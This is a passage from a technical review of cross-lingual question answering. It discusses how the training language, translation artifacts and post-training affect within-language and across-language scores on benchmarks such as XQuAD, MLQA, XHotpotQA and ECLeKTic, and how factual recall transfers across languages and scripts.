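The first bracket compares how well each model does in its own training language, which does not measure transfer. In the ratio that Turc and colleagues prefer, a model always scores 1 in its own training language, so this term cancels when we compare two training languages.

Reporting only the average score in languages other than the training language creates a different problem, because that average also rises when a model knows more. Bajpai and colleagues found that a 120-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% of factual questions correctly in the target languages and a 20-billion-parameter model in the same family answered 18.0%, although both models scored the same on the study's measure of transfer.

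The German-trained mBERT scored 77.5 in English and 72.9 in German. The Russian-trained one also scored higher in English than in Russian. So English fine-tuning can't be the only reason for the high English scores on XQuAD. mBERT is probably better at English, and the English items are also the only ones that aren't translations.

### Does English lose because it is the original?

The 2020 experiments suggest a reason to doubt the advantage of German and Russian on XNLI. XNLI's test items are translations in every language but English, and a model trained on German data, unlike one trained on English data, has also learned from translated text. Turc and colleagues tested whether machine translation was responsible by training on human translations instead, and found the same languages ahead of English. But this control can't rule out that the advantage comes from training on translated text,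 because human translations are translated text too.

A fairer comparison also puts the English data through translation. In the 2020 experiments, XLM-R averaged 83.2 on XNLI after training on English data translated into Finnish and back, 83.4 after training on Finnish and 82.9 after training on Spanish, so the advantage over English almost vanished. For question answering, Turc and colleagues made a similar comparison by translating 6,800 Finnish questions from TyDiQA into English, German and Russian. mT5 scored 4.8 points higher when trained on the English translations than on the German ones, and 10.2 points higher than on the Russian ones. A version of mT5 with much less pretraining, spread evenly across languages, showed almost no difference.

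On XQuAD, too, English was the best training language for the standard mT5, by 3.0 points over German and 4.2 over Russian, while for mBERT it was the worst of the three. One possible reason for mT5's result is that some XQuAD answers outside English are still in Latin letters, such as "Lady Gaga" in a Greek passage. These make up 9.4% of the Greek answers, and mT5 lost the most on Greek when trained on German or Russian instead of English. Turc and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since mBERT was tested on the same answers and did better with Russian than with English.

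The ranking of training languages differs on other tasks. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026), English and Japanese were strong training languages for all four models, and Russian was among the weakest. Transfer also depended on direction, as one model scored 0.642 on Chinese after training on Japanese but 0.451 on Japanese after training on Chinese. When the examples are in a prompt instead of the training data, English is often the worst choice, according to *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026).

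### Eight training languages and two levels of difficulty

Every training set above is a translation of a single original. In *mCSQA*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) instead generated separate five-option commonsense questions in eight languages from a multilingual database of everyday facts. Some questions test distinctions that translation would erase. The English verbs "roast", "broil", "grill", "toast" and "bake" can all be translated as the same Japanese verb, so a question about which one applies to a cake has no sensible Japanese version.

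In the study by Sakai and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote the questions and then tried to answer them. The questions it answered correctly formed the easy set. Human checkers reviewed the rest, and the ones they agreed on formed the hard set. The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R separately in each of the eight languages and tested each model in all eight. They reported each score as a share of the score of the model trained in the test language, as Turc and colleagues recommend. Most language pairs lost less than 10% on easy questions, but the loss exceeded 20% on hard ones.

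These percentages depend on the starting score. XLM-R trained and tested in German scored 81.2 on easy questions and 49.1 on hard ones, so losses of 10% and 20% are similar in points, at 8.1 and 9.8. But guessing among five options would score about 20, and as a share of the score above that, the losses are about 13% and 34%. Hard questions do seem to transfer worse, though the hard set may also contain more flawed questions, as Sakai and colleagues acknowledge.

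They conclude that questions needing deep background knowledge call for training data in the language itself. That is plausible for distinctions like the Japanese one, but in five of eight cases a model trained on the seven other languages together beat the model trained only on the test language, probably in part because it had several times as many examples.

### Effects on the within-across gap

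The within-across gap is much less sensitive to most of these problems, because differences between languages cancel over a full grid, as they did for MLQA. Suppose a translated question lowers the score by 3 points, a translated passage lowers it by 2, and only the English data is original. In a test with English, German and Hindi, the German and Hindi same-language pairs lose 5 points each and the English pair loses none, an average loss of 3.3. The six mixed pairs lose 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 5 points, which also averages 3.3. The within-across gap doesn't change, while the transfer gap grows by 5 points.

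The same reasoning applies to a model's weaker knowledge of a language, information that translation removed from all versions of an item, and most of the advantage of the training language. All three affect the transfer gap but largely cancel out in the within-across gap, as long as the test includes every combination of languages.

Word overlap depends on both the question and the passage, so translating them separately removes some of the words they share in same-language pairs. Mixed-language pairs share few words to begin with, so the gap between within-language and across-language scores shrinks, and the model looks better at connecting languages than it is. Consistent translation preserves the shared words and keeps the gap larger. This may be one reason why XLM-R's scores dropped far more on mixed-language pairs in XQuAD than in XNLI, although the tasks and scoring also differ.

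Misalignment could affect both gaps, but the 2023 estimate covers only the loss from applying a skill learned in English to Spanish text. Mixed pairs also require the model to link a Spanish question to an English passage. A model can be much better at one of these abilities than the other, as XLM-R's results on XQuAD showed.

It is still unknown how the training language affects results when the question and passage are in different languages. XLM-R and mBERT did better with English questions than with English passages. If English fine-tuning explains this, an mBERT fine-tuned on Russian should do best with Russian questions. Turc and colleagues trained such a model but tested it only on questions and passages in the same language.

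## Large language models: the gap before and after fine-tuning

The experiments on MLQA and XQuAD mostly used encoders, which mark an answer in the passage after fine-tuning on English questions. Large language models write their answers as text and can attempt the task without task-specific fine-tuning. The prompt contains the passage, the question and sometimes a few solved examples.

Developers train large language models in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. Post-training covers many tasks and often several languages, so it differs a lot from fine-tuning an encoder on SQuAD.

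### English passages with questions in other languages

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, tested more than 40 models on XQuAD in twelve languages, the original eleven plus Romanian. In their across-language test (en-x), the passage and answer are in English and the question is in one of the other languages. In their within-language test (x-x), the question, passage and answer are all in the same non-English language. Each prompt included two solved examples.

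The table shows the average F1 over the eleven languages for seven open models, before and after post-training. All seven came out in 2024.

| Model | Released | Base, within | Base, across | Post-trained, within | Post-trained, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July | 70.3 | 49.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July | 74.7 | 58.7 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | May | 64.9 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 56.6 |
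| Qwen 2.5 7B | September | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September | 81.2 | 78.9 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June | 72.9 | 66.8 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V2 Lite 16B | May | 57.7 | 44.7 | 50.0 | 54.0 |

Every base model scored higher when the question and passage shared a language. After post-training, the five smaller models scored higher when the languages differed, but the two models with 70 billion parameters or more did not. Among the models that Gao and colleagues tested only in post-trained form, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 78.8 across languages and 75.7 within the same language. DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) also scored higher across languages, but GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) scored higher within the same language.

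Developers rarely publish what their post-training data contains, so Gao and colleagues also post-trained the Llama 8B base model themselves, using Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions. This raised the across-language score from 49.0 to 70.8 and lowered the within-language score from 70.3 to 66.8. Meta's own post-training had a similar effect.

### How English passages affect the comparison

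Gao and colleagues suggest that the small post-trained models have become better at using their English to answer questions in other languages. That may be right, but the reversed sign doesn't show that mixing languages no longer hurts their performance. The across-language test replaces, for example, the Hindi passage of the within-language test with an English one. Most of these models read English best, so the easier passage can raise the score by more than the language mismatch lowers it.

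The formula used for MLQA, with a part *b* for the passage language and a penalty *m* for mixing, makes this explicit. For a question in language *x*, the part for the question language cancels, and the difference between Gao and colleagues' two tests is:

$$E(x,x) - E(x,en) = m - (b_{en} - b_x)$$

For GPT-4o this difference is −3.1. It could result from a penalty of 1 point if English passages were worth 4.1 points more than the others, or from a penalty of 4 points if they were worth 7.1 points more.

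The mismatch cost would separate the two effects, but it also needs the score for English questions about passages in the other language, which Gao and colleagues did not measure. If we assume that a model handles English questions and passages at least as well as those in other languages, the penalty is at least the difference in the formula and at most the loss when the question changes from English to the other language and the passage stays in English.

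The penalty is therefore between 21.3 and 27.0 points for the Llama 8B base model, which scored 76.0 with English questions and English passages. After post-training, it is between 0 and 5.8. The range is 0 to 4.5 for GPT-4o and about 1 to 10 for the post-trained Llama 70B. So post-training did make the penalty for mixed pairs much smaller for Llama 8B, even though the reversed sign overstates the improvement. The assumption fails for the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, which did better in the other languages than in English.

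Like XLM-R, the Llama 8B base model did far worse on questions in other languages when the passage was in English than when it was in the same language as the question. Some of this weakness probably comes from pretraining, not only from fine-tuning on English questions, which had seemed a likely cause. The Llama base model had no such fine-tuning, and the two examples it was given already showed the mixed-language format.

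Across-language answers are always in English, while within-language answers are in eleven languages, and F1 may not treat these languages equally. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave exact matches to the reference answer more often in Chinese than in German (54.3% against 40.3%), yet its F1 was lower in Chinese (65.7 against 67.9). This would happen if the scorer did not split Chinese text into words, because a partly correct answer would then earn almost nothing. That would lower the within-language average slightly.

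### The effect of the prompt

The reversal also depends on the solved examples. When Gao and colleagues removed them, the post-trained Llama 8B averaged 54.7 within languages and 51.1 across them, and GPT-4o averaged 66.9 and 63.3. Both models were again better when the question and passage shared a language. By the same reasoning as before, GPT-4o's penalty for mixing languages without the examples is between 3.6 and 10.9 points.

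Two examples unsurprisingly help with an unusual format, because they show the model that a Greek question about an English passage needs a short English answer. Carrino and colleagues saw a similar effect when training on about a thousand translated questions halved mBERT's gap on MLQA, although that training changed the model's weights.

The choice of prompt may also have favoured the across-language scores. Gao and colleagues tried two layouts for each model, with the instructions before or after the examples, and kept the one that gave the higher across-language score. They do not report how much the scores differed between layouts, so the effect could be small. But a different prompt might easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between two tests.

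### Wrong answers and the right sentence

A model can fail a mixed pair without misreading anything, for example by giving the correct answer in the wrong language. Gao and colleagues therefore sorted the wrong answers in the across-language test, using a language detector to find answers in the question's language and another language model to find gibberish, refusals and blank answers.

Among the post-trained models, answers in the wrong language made up less than 5% of the errors, and the other three types together less than 6%. Some base models were very different. About 60% of the Llama 70B base model's wrong answers were in the question's language instead of English, compared with 0.2% after post-training. Part of that model's improvement on mixed pairs therefore came from learning which language to answer in. This doesn't apply to the 8B base model, which made almost no such errors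 and still scored only 49.0.

Gao and colleagues then estimated how often a model finds the right part of the passage, regardless of the answer it writes. They altered one piece of the passage at a time and measured how much each change affected the model's output. If the piece containing the correct answer had the largest effect, they counted the item as located. The table compares the percentage of items located with F1, for English passages only.

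| Model | Located, English question | Located, other question | F1, English question | F1, other question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 35.1 | 36.4 | 76.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 93.8 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 47.9 | 57.0 | 82.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 95.4 | 93.5 | 83.3 | 73.1 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that post-trained models can find the answer in a mixed pair but often fail to use this ability. The evidence for the 70B model is fairly good. When the question was not in English, it located the right piece almost as often as before post-training, but its F1 fell by 10.2 points. For the 8B model, the percentage of right pieces located fell by 7.1 points and F1 by 5.8, so worse search could explain the whole loss.

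Finding the right piece of text is also easier than giving the exact answer. A model that finds the correct sentence but copies too much of it gets full credit for locating the answer but only partial credit on F1. Even people lost F1 points on SQuAD by including extra words.

The figures for the base models are harder to believe. The 8B base model could hardly reach an F1 of 76.0 on English questions if it found the right piece only 35% of the time. The estimate covers everything a model writes until it stops, and base models often continue past the answer, which may partly explain the low figures. Using only the first step of the answer raises the 8B figure to 66.6 but leaves the 70B figure at 47.5. So some of the apparent jump after post-training probably comes from the estimation method.

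### Two phases inside the model

Gao and colleagues propose that a model handles a mixed pair in two phases. It first encodes the question in a form largely independent of its language, then matches this encoding against the English passage and copies the answer. They tested the idea on Llama models, which process text in a series of layers (32 in the 8B model), each working on the output of the one before.

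One analysis estimated when the model stops using the question and the passage by finding the layer at which 95% of each one's influence on the output had accumulated. This layer was earlier for the question than for the passage in every language. The layers also varied less on items that the model answered well in every language than on items where it did much better in English.

The other measurement was the similarity between the model's internal encodings of the same item in English and in another language. Encodings of any two questions in one language are somewhat similar, so Gao and colleagues divided the similarity between translations by the similarity between unrelated items in the other language. For questions, this ratio peaked about a third of the way through the layers. For the last position of the input, where the model begins to predict its answer, the ratio levelled off at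 a high value about halfway through.

In the base models, the ratio at this last position fell sharply in the final few layers, although the correct output was the same English answer whatever the question's language. Post-training made the fall much smaller in the 8B model and turned it into a rise for languages written in the Latin alphabet. The fall remained steep in the 70B model. Gao and colleagues think this partly explains why the larger model still loses more on mixed pairs, and suspect its post-training was too limited and favoured languages similar to English.

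The measurements fit the two-phase account but are weaker evidence for its details. Even when everything is in English, a model has to use the question before it can copy an answer, so we can infer little about languages from the order of the phases. The similarity ratios are more relevant, but nobody altered the encodings to see whether the answers changed. Gao and colleagues attribute the first phase to pretraining and the second to post-training, yet they found both phases in the base models. Their results suggest a more limited role for post-training, mainly in the last few layers.

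### Changing only the passage's language

In their clearest comparison, Gao and colleagues kept the passage in English and changed the language of the question. In August 2026, da Silva and Eicher did the opposite, keeping the questions and answers in English and changing the language of the passage. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.

The passages were 150 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work from English into many languages that have little text online. Each article was available in English, Portuguese and up to 16 other languages, including Fon, Aymara and Samoan. Each model received a whole article and answered all its questions, about 41 on average, in one response.

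The headline loss of 7.8 F1 points, from an English score of 45.6, covers only questions that require inference or interpretation. Across models, it ranged from 6.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 6.3 for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 10.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest English score. The loss was 24.2 points on questions about a literal detail, 16.6 on those that gather facts from several places, and 4.4 on the deepest questions. It was 15.2 on study questions written by the articles' editors. The average loss therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions.

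Portuguese lost 6.1 points, compared with an average of 7.8 for the other 16 languages, and Swahili lost less than Portuguese. Models have plenty of Portuguese text to learn from, so the Portuguese loss should have been small if it mainly measured how poorly a model reads a language.

Some of this loss probably comes from the English reference answers, which favour a model that can copy from an English passage. Da Silva and Eicher had two language models classify the errors in a sample of 2,000 pairs of answers. Answers classed as correct still scored lower on F1, on average, when the passage was not in English. F1 also correlated only weakly (0.23) with human ratings of the answers.

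Scoring doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Human raters compared two answers that the same model gave to the same question, each based on a passage in a different language. They preferred the answer from the language with more online text in 85 of the 138 cases where they made a choice. This is modest support for a real difference in quality, because the raters often disagreed with one another on other judgements.

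Given only the questions, without a passage, four of the five models scored 28.5 on average. Adding the English article raised the average by 14.7 points, the Portuguese article by 8.7 and the Fon article by only 0.6. This test used just 36 questions, but it suggests that the 17% loss understates the problem, because many of the remaining points did not come from the passage.

Article length is not the main cause either. On a subset of 40 articles, da Silva and Eicher gave the models only the paragraphs relevant to each question, and the loss grew from 11.8 to 14.6 points. They also found a loss of 13.6 points for three of the models on FLORES-200, a separate collection of translated text, where results were again worst in Fon, Aymara and Ayacucho Quechua.

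This design has no test with the question and passage both in Portuguese or both in Fon, so it can't measure the gap between within-language and across-language performance. If we again assume that models read English at least as well, mixing languages lowers scores on the inference and interpretation questions by at most 7.8 points on average, and possibly by much less.

### Fine-tuning on English and on translations

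Neither study fine-tuned a model specifically to answer questions. Barati and colleagues did so for their 24-language benchmark, XHotpotQA. They built it from HotpotQA, an English set whose questions usually need facts from two paragraphs. GPT-4o mini (July 2024) translated each question and its answer into one randomly chosen language and each paragraph into another.

One Portuguese question asks which young-adult science-fantasy series has companion books about enslaved worlds. A Swedish paragraph identifies one of the companion books, and a Dutch paragraph describes the series, *Animorphs*. The model has to combine the two paragraphs and answer in Portuguese.

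Barati and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B only the sentences needed to answer each question, so it did not have to search for them. They compared the post-trained model, given one solved example, with versions fine-tuned on English HotpotQA or on its mixed-language translation.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One example in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 21.9 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuned on English | 14.4 | 28.5 |
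| Fine-tuned on mixed-language translations | 39.9 | 53.4 |
| The same, with further training on written explanations | 41.7 | 55.6 |

With one example and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 50.8, lower than a much smaller model trained on translations. But fine-tuning the small model on English made it worse. Encoders such as mBERT can't answer questions until they are fine-tuned, so English examples usually help them. A post-trained language model can already answer questions in many languages, and English fine-tuning can damage that ability.

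Exact match fell by about a third and F1 by about an eighth. Barati and colleagues suggest that the English examples narrowed the model to English text. Another possible cause is that a model trained only on English answers may answer a Portuguese question in English, which would usually score zero even if the model had understood the paragraphs. Barati and colleagues did not check which language the answers were in.

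The large gain from translated training also has several possible causes. The training examples had the same mixed-language format as the test, and GPT-4o mini translated both. The model may have learned to connect languages, to handle the format, or to cope with GPT-4o mini's translations. A version trained on translations into a single language would help separate these effects.

Barati and colleagues could not recompute these scores because they no longer had the complete predictions of the English-trained and translation-trained models, so they describe the scores as historical evidence. They could rescore the model trained to pick out the relevant sentences, and got 84.4 where the original record had 84.2, which is reassuring about their records in general. Still, the 3.7-point drop after English fine-tuning comes from a single training run and deserves much less confidence than the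 21-point gain from translations.

Languages in XHotpotQA were assigned at random, so it has no same-language control. None of its 7,405 test items is entirely in one language, and only 14 have both key paragraphs in the question's language. Barati and colleagues could therefore compare only degrees of mixing. Three models without fine-tuning scored 10.3 to 15.8 points lower when neither key paragraph was in the question's language than when one was. The difference was only 1.7 points for the model trained to pick out relevant sentences.

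This resembles what Gao and colleagues found for Llama 70B, which located the right part of the passage almost as well when questions were in other languages but gave worse answers. In XHotpotQA, the language of the answer may be a large part of the reason. On questions that link two paragraphs, the same three models scored 14.4 to 21.5 points higher when the paragraph containing the answer was in the question's language, which lets a model copy the answer instead of translating it.

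### Questions the passage does not answer

All these tests assume that the passage contains the answer. *Cross-Lingual Extractive Question Answering with Unanswerable Questions* (Gorodissky, Sulem and Roth, 2025) extends the across-language task that Lewis and colleagues defined for MLQA to questions the passage does not answer. It introduces two test sets, miXQuAD and MLQA-IDK, and compares fine-tuned models with models that received only examples in the prompt. A smaller fine-tuned model did better on questions with an answer, while a larger prompted model did better at recognising questions without one.

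The gap may differ between answerable and unanswerable questions because a change of language may push a model towards saying that there is no answer. In Sen and Saffari's English tests, models were worse at recognising unanswerable questions when the question shared many words with the passage. A question and passage in different languages share few words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer should more often say that there is none, whether or not that is correct. Its score would then fall on answerable questions and rise on unanswerable ones.

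An average over answerable and unanswerable questions can hide a drop in across-language performance on the answerable ones. Suppose half the questions have no answer, and a model scores 80 on answerable questions and 60 on unanswerable ones within a language, but 65 and 75 across languages. Its average is 70 in both settings, so the within-across gap is zero even though the model has lost 15 points on answerable questions.

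## Questions without a passage: facts learned in one language and asked for in another

All the tests described so far gave the model a text to read, but in closed-book question answering the model must answer from what it learned in training. In *ECLeKTic*, a Google Research blog post, Goldman and Shaham (2025) imagine a traveller in eastern Java who hears about the Sarwadharma inscription, an artifact from the time of King Kertanagara, and asks a language model about it. Most text about the inscription is probably in Indonesian, but the traveller may well ask in English.

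Without a passage, "within" means asking in the language in which the model learned the fact, and "across" means asking in another language. If A(s, t) is the accuracy on facts learned in language s and asked for in language t, then:

$$\text{closed-book gap} = A(s,s) - A(s,t)$$

Without a passage, the model has to understand the question, recall the fact and answer in the question's language. Accuracy can drop at any of these steps, so the gap between languages depends on stored knowledge as well as reading. To measure the gap, researchers also need to know which language the model learned a fact in, which is hard because web text repeats popular facts in many languages. Researchers have therefore invented facts or chosen ones documented in only one language, while *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) controls which language each fact appears in during pretraining.

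### Invented facts in 17 languages

*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* uses 100 question-answer pairs about an imaginary future, written in English by GPT-4o and translated into 16 other languages with Google Translate. In one pair, the question is how individuals track their health in 2048, and the answer is "genetic analytics". Before training, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B consistently failed to answer the questions in any language, so the facts were new to them.

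The researchers called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Seven of the 17 languages met this definition: Tamil, Mongolian, Welsh, Swahili, Zulu, Turkmen and Scottish Gaelic. The label depends on the amount of training text, so Tamil is low-resource even though it has more speakers than Italian, which is high-resource.

In the fine-tuning experiment, a model went through the 100 pairs in one language 12 times, then answered reworded versions of the questions in all 17 languages. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4o-mini scored 97% in English and 19% in Zulu after learning the facts in English.

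If Zulu is close to the low-resource average, most of the 78-point drop comes from the facts not carrying over from English, rather than from GPT-4o-mini answering badly in Zulu. When the model was trained and tested in the same language, it scored above 90% in the high-resource languages and about 80% in the low-resource ones, although it needed eight passes through the data to reach 80% in the low-resource languages and only three in the others.

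New facts carried over more easily to high-resource languages than to low-resource ones, and especially well among Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. Speakers of low-resource languages are therefore doubly disadvantaged, because the model learns facts less well from text in their language and is less able to use facts from other languages when answering in theirs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers put the facts in the prompt instead of training on them. The model only had to read a fact in one language and answer in another, much like the mixed pairs in MLQA and XQuAD. Accuracy was higher than after fine-tuning, though it was still better for high-resource languages. This suggests that much of the loss after fine-tuning comes from failing to recall the fact, since the model can often answer in another language when the fact is in the prompt.

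The study used only 100 facts, with answers of one or two words, and the model saw each fact repeatedly in almost the same form. Models learn real facts from many documents that phrase them differently, so the gaps may not be the same size for knowledge from pretraining.

### ECLeKTic: facts from one Wikipedia

*ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests real facts instead. It uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, assuming that a model would have met the facts mainly in that language, called the source language. One example is the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model should easily answer a question about this in German but may struggle in Korean.

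The team sampled 100 articles from each language's Wikipedia as of July 2023, all with at least 200 characters and 100 views that year. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and questions that nobody could answer without seeing the article. Gemini translated the remaining questions and answers into the other 11 languages, using English as an intermediate language, and human annotators checked the translations. The final set has 384 questions, from 16 originally in German to 64 in Hindi, for a total of 4,608 items across all 12 languages.

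Goldman and colleagues defined two scores. Let D be the set of all items, each a question in one target language, and let K be the set of items the model answers correctly in the source language. For each item i, let cᵢ be 1 if the model answers correctly in both the source and target languages, and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{overall success} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} c_i \qquad\qquad \text{transfer score} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} c_i$$

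Overall success covers every question, while the transfer score covers only those that the model got right in the source language. Dividing overall success by the transfer score gives |K|/|D|, the accuracy in the source language, which is in the last column of the table.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score | Source-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
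| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.6 | 62.3 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 | 22 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 38.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 | 9 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success and Olmo 2 7B the lowest on both scores. GPT-4o transferred a slightly larger share of the facts it recalled in the source language than Gemini 2.0 Pro did, but it recalled fewer facts. The small models failed mostly because they couldn't recall the facts even in the source language. Among seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then gained only about 7 points over a fivefold increase in size, while overall success kept improving.

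The test relies on Wikipedia to indicate which languages a fact appears in, but a fact missing from the Korean Wikipedia can still appear on Korean websites. Goldman and colleagues made a second version from the most-viewed articles that were missing in at least one language. The models ranked in the same order, with Gemini 2.0 Pro scoring 36.7 overall and 67.8 on transfer. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on obscure topics, but it doesn't show which languages a model learned each fact from.

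### Names and scripts

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5 for Portuguese facts asked for in Japanese to 100 for German facts asked for in Indonesian. The 100 is based on very few questions, because only 16 came from German and the model missed many of those when asked in German. Transfer was high among languages in Latin script, including Indonesian, which isn't related to the others. It also depended on direction, averaging 78.6 for facts from Hindi asked for in other languages and 59.6 for facts from other languages asked for in Hindi.

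Bajpai and colleagues found that script matters much less when a question calls for reasoning. They compared target languages that share the source language's script with those that don't, using a slope measure on which 100 means equal success in the source and target languages. On ECLeKTic, the average over 20 models was 79.1 for languages that share the script and 61.7 for those that don't. On a set of school mathematics problems, the averages were 89.6 and 89.1.

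A likely reason for the drop between languages is that factual questions contain names, which look different in another script. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested this by restoring the source-language spelling of names in translated questions. For Gemini 2.0 models, this alone recovered 60% to 70% of the drop between source and target languages. But an unfamiliar spelling doesn't always prevent a correct answer. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a place in India, in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

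### Stored knowledge that a model doesn't retrieve

Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Telling it to use its knowledge in another language raised the transfer score from 62.3 to only 64.4. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 75.8. Since the hints didn't contain the answers, the model must have stored some facts that it failed to retrieve from the question alone.

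When the prompt included the source-language text, the task became the across-language reading test again, and the model almost solved it, with a transfer score of 96.0 and overall success of 94.3. A model can therefore read well across languages and still have a large closed-book gap. These scores aren't comparable with F1 on XQuAD, because another model judged whether each answer was correct and gave no penalty for extra words.

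Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, raised the accuracy of six models by changing the language in which the models reasoned. On ECLeKTic, accuracy rose by 6 points over answering directly when the models reasoned in the language of the question, by 9 when they reasoned in English, and by 15 when they first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language themselves. The best method raised accuracy by up to 21 points but required more computation.

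Letting a model choose the language gave slightly higher accuracy (53.1%) than telling it the right one (51.0%). The extra computation can't explain the whole gain, because reasoning in the question's language took about as much computation as reasoning in a chosen language and helped far less. Diskind and colleagues saw similar gains on facts that have Wikipedia articles in all 13 languages of another test. So even when a fact is documented in the question's language, a model may recall it more easily through a different one.

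### Scores from 2026

Bajpai and colleagues published scores for newer models in June 2026. The table shows accuracy outside the source language, the closed-book gap, the transfer score and the slope.

| Model | Target accuracy | Gap | Transfer score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 6.4 | 66.0 | 81.7 |
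| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1 | 8.7 | 70.0 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 29.4 | 13.3 | 44.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.4 | 2.4 | 61.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.6 | 5.5 | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.6 | 0.8 | 32.1 | 48.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored best on every measure except the gap, which was smallest for Gemma 3 1B, but only because that model answered almost no questions correctly in any language. Multiplying Gemini 3 Flash's source accuracy of 68.5 by its transfer score gives an overall success of about 53, compared with 41.6 for Gemini 2.0 Pro a year earlier. The two studies judged answers differently, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress.

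Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering halved its gap across languages. About 95% of its reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, and the reasoning was 15% longer when the question wasn't in the source language. Bajpai and colleagues expected the model to translate the questions into English first, but it didn't do so explicitly.

They seem too pessimistic in describing progress on ECLeKTic as stalled. When they split the models strictly by training cutoff, the median slope was 65 for those with cutoffs before January 2025 and 75 for the rest. But the newer models had a median of 98 on the mathematics problems, so recalling facts across languages remains much harder than reasoning across them.

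The transfer score can be low even when a model does equally well in both languages. Suppose a model answers a question correctly three times out of ten in both Hindi and Hebrew. When it is right in Hindi, it has only a 30% chance of being right in Hebrew, so its transfer score on such questions would be 30, as if most of its knowledge had failed to transfer.

### Biased errors and scattered answers

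Piratla and colleagues asked whether models get facts wrong in other languages because the facts are missing or because the answers vary more. One example is a Hindi-sourced question about when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but often got it wrong in Hebrew.

If the fact were unavailable in Hebrew, the guesses would have no connection to 1992. Piratla and colleagues call this a biased error. If the model had the fact but held it less firmly, its guesses would scatter around 1992, which they call an unbiased error. They describe the unbiased case with a score z for each possible answer y and a scale α that sets how strongly the model favours high scores:

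$$P_{\text{source}}(y) \propto e^{\alpha_s z_y}, \qquad P_{\text{target}}(y) \propto e^{\alpha_t z_y}, \qquad 0 < \alpha_t < \alpha_s$$

The answers rank in the same order in both languages, but their probabilities are closer together in the target language. In the biased case, a different answer ranks first.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answers 1992 in 90% of its Hindi replies and 40% of its Hebrew replies, and spreads the rest evenly over six other years. With one reply in each language, the gap is 50 points. If we instead take the most common of ten replies in each language, breaking ties at random, the Hindi answer is almost always 1992. The Hebrew answer is 1992 about 76% of the time, because each reply is four times as likely to be 1992 as any other year. The gap falls to about 24 points and keeps shrinking with more replies, although the model has not changed.

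Voting doesn't help with a biased error. If 60% of the Hebrew replies were 1986 and only 20% were 1992, voting would choose 1986 even more often than a single reply does, and the gap would grow. The effect of voting can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of error.

Piratla and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from five models. As they combined more replies, the answers in the source and target languages moved closer together. They estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of questions in a multiple-choice test with answer options in mixed languages.

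The 90% figure is probably too high. For ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues converted the replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning, averaged them and checked whether the averages were about as close as correct answers in two languages usually are. Ten wrong guesses at a film character's name could have an average close to the right name. Questions that ask for a year are a stricter test, and on these the accuracy gap was no longer statistically significant for three of four models after ten replies. But they make up only about 18% of the set, roughly 70 questions before translation, so the test could easily miss a real gap of a few points.

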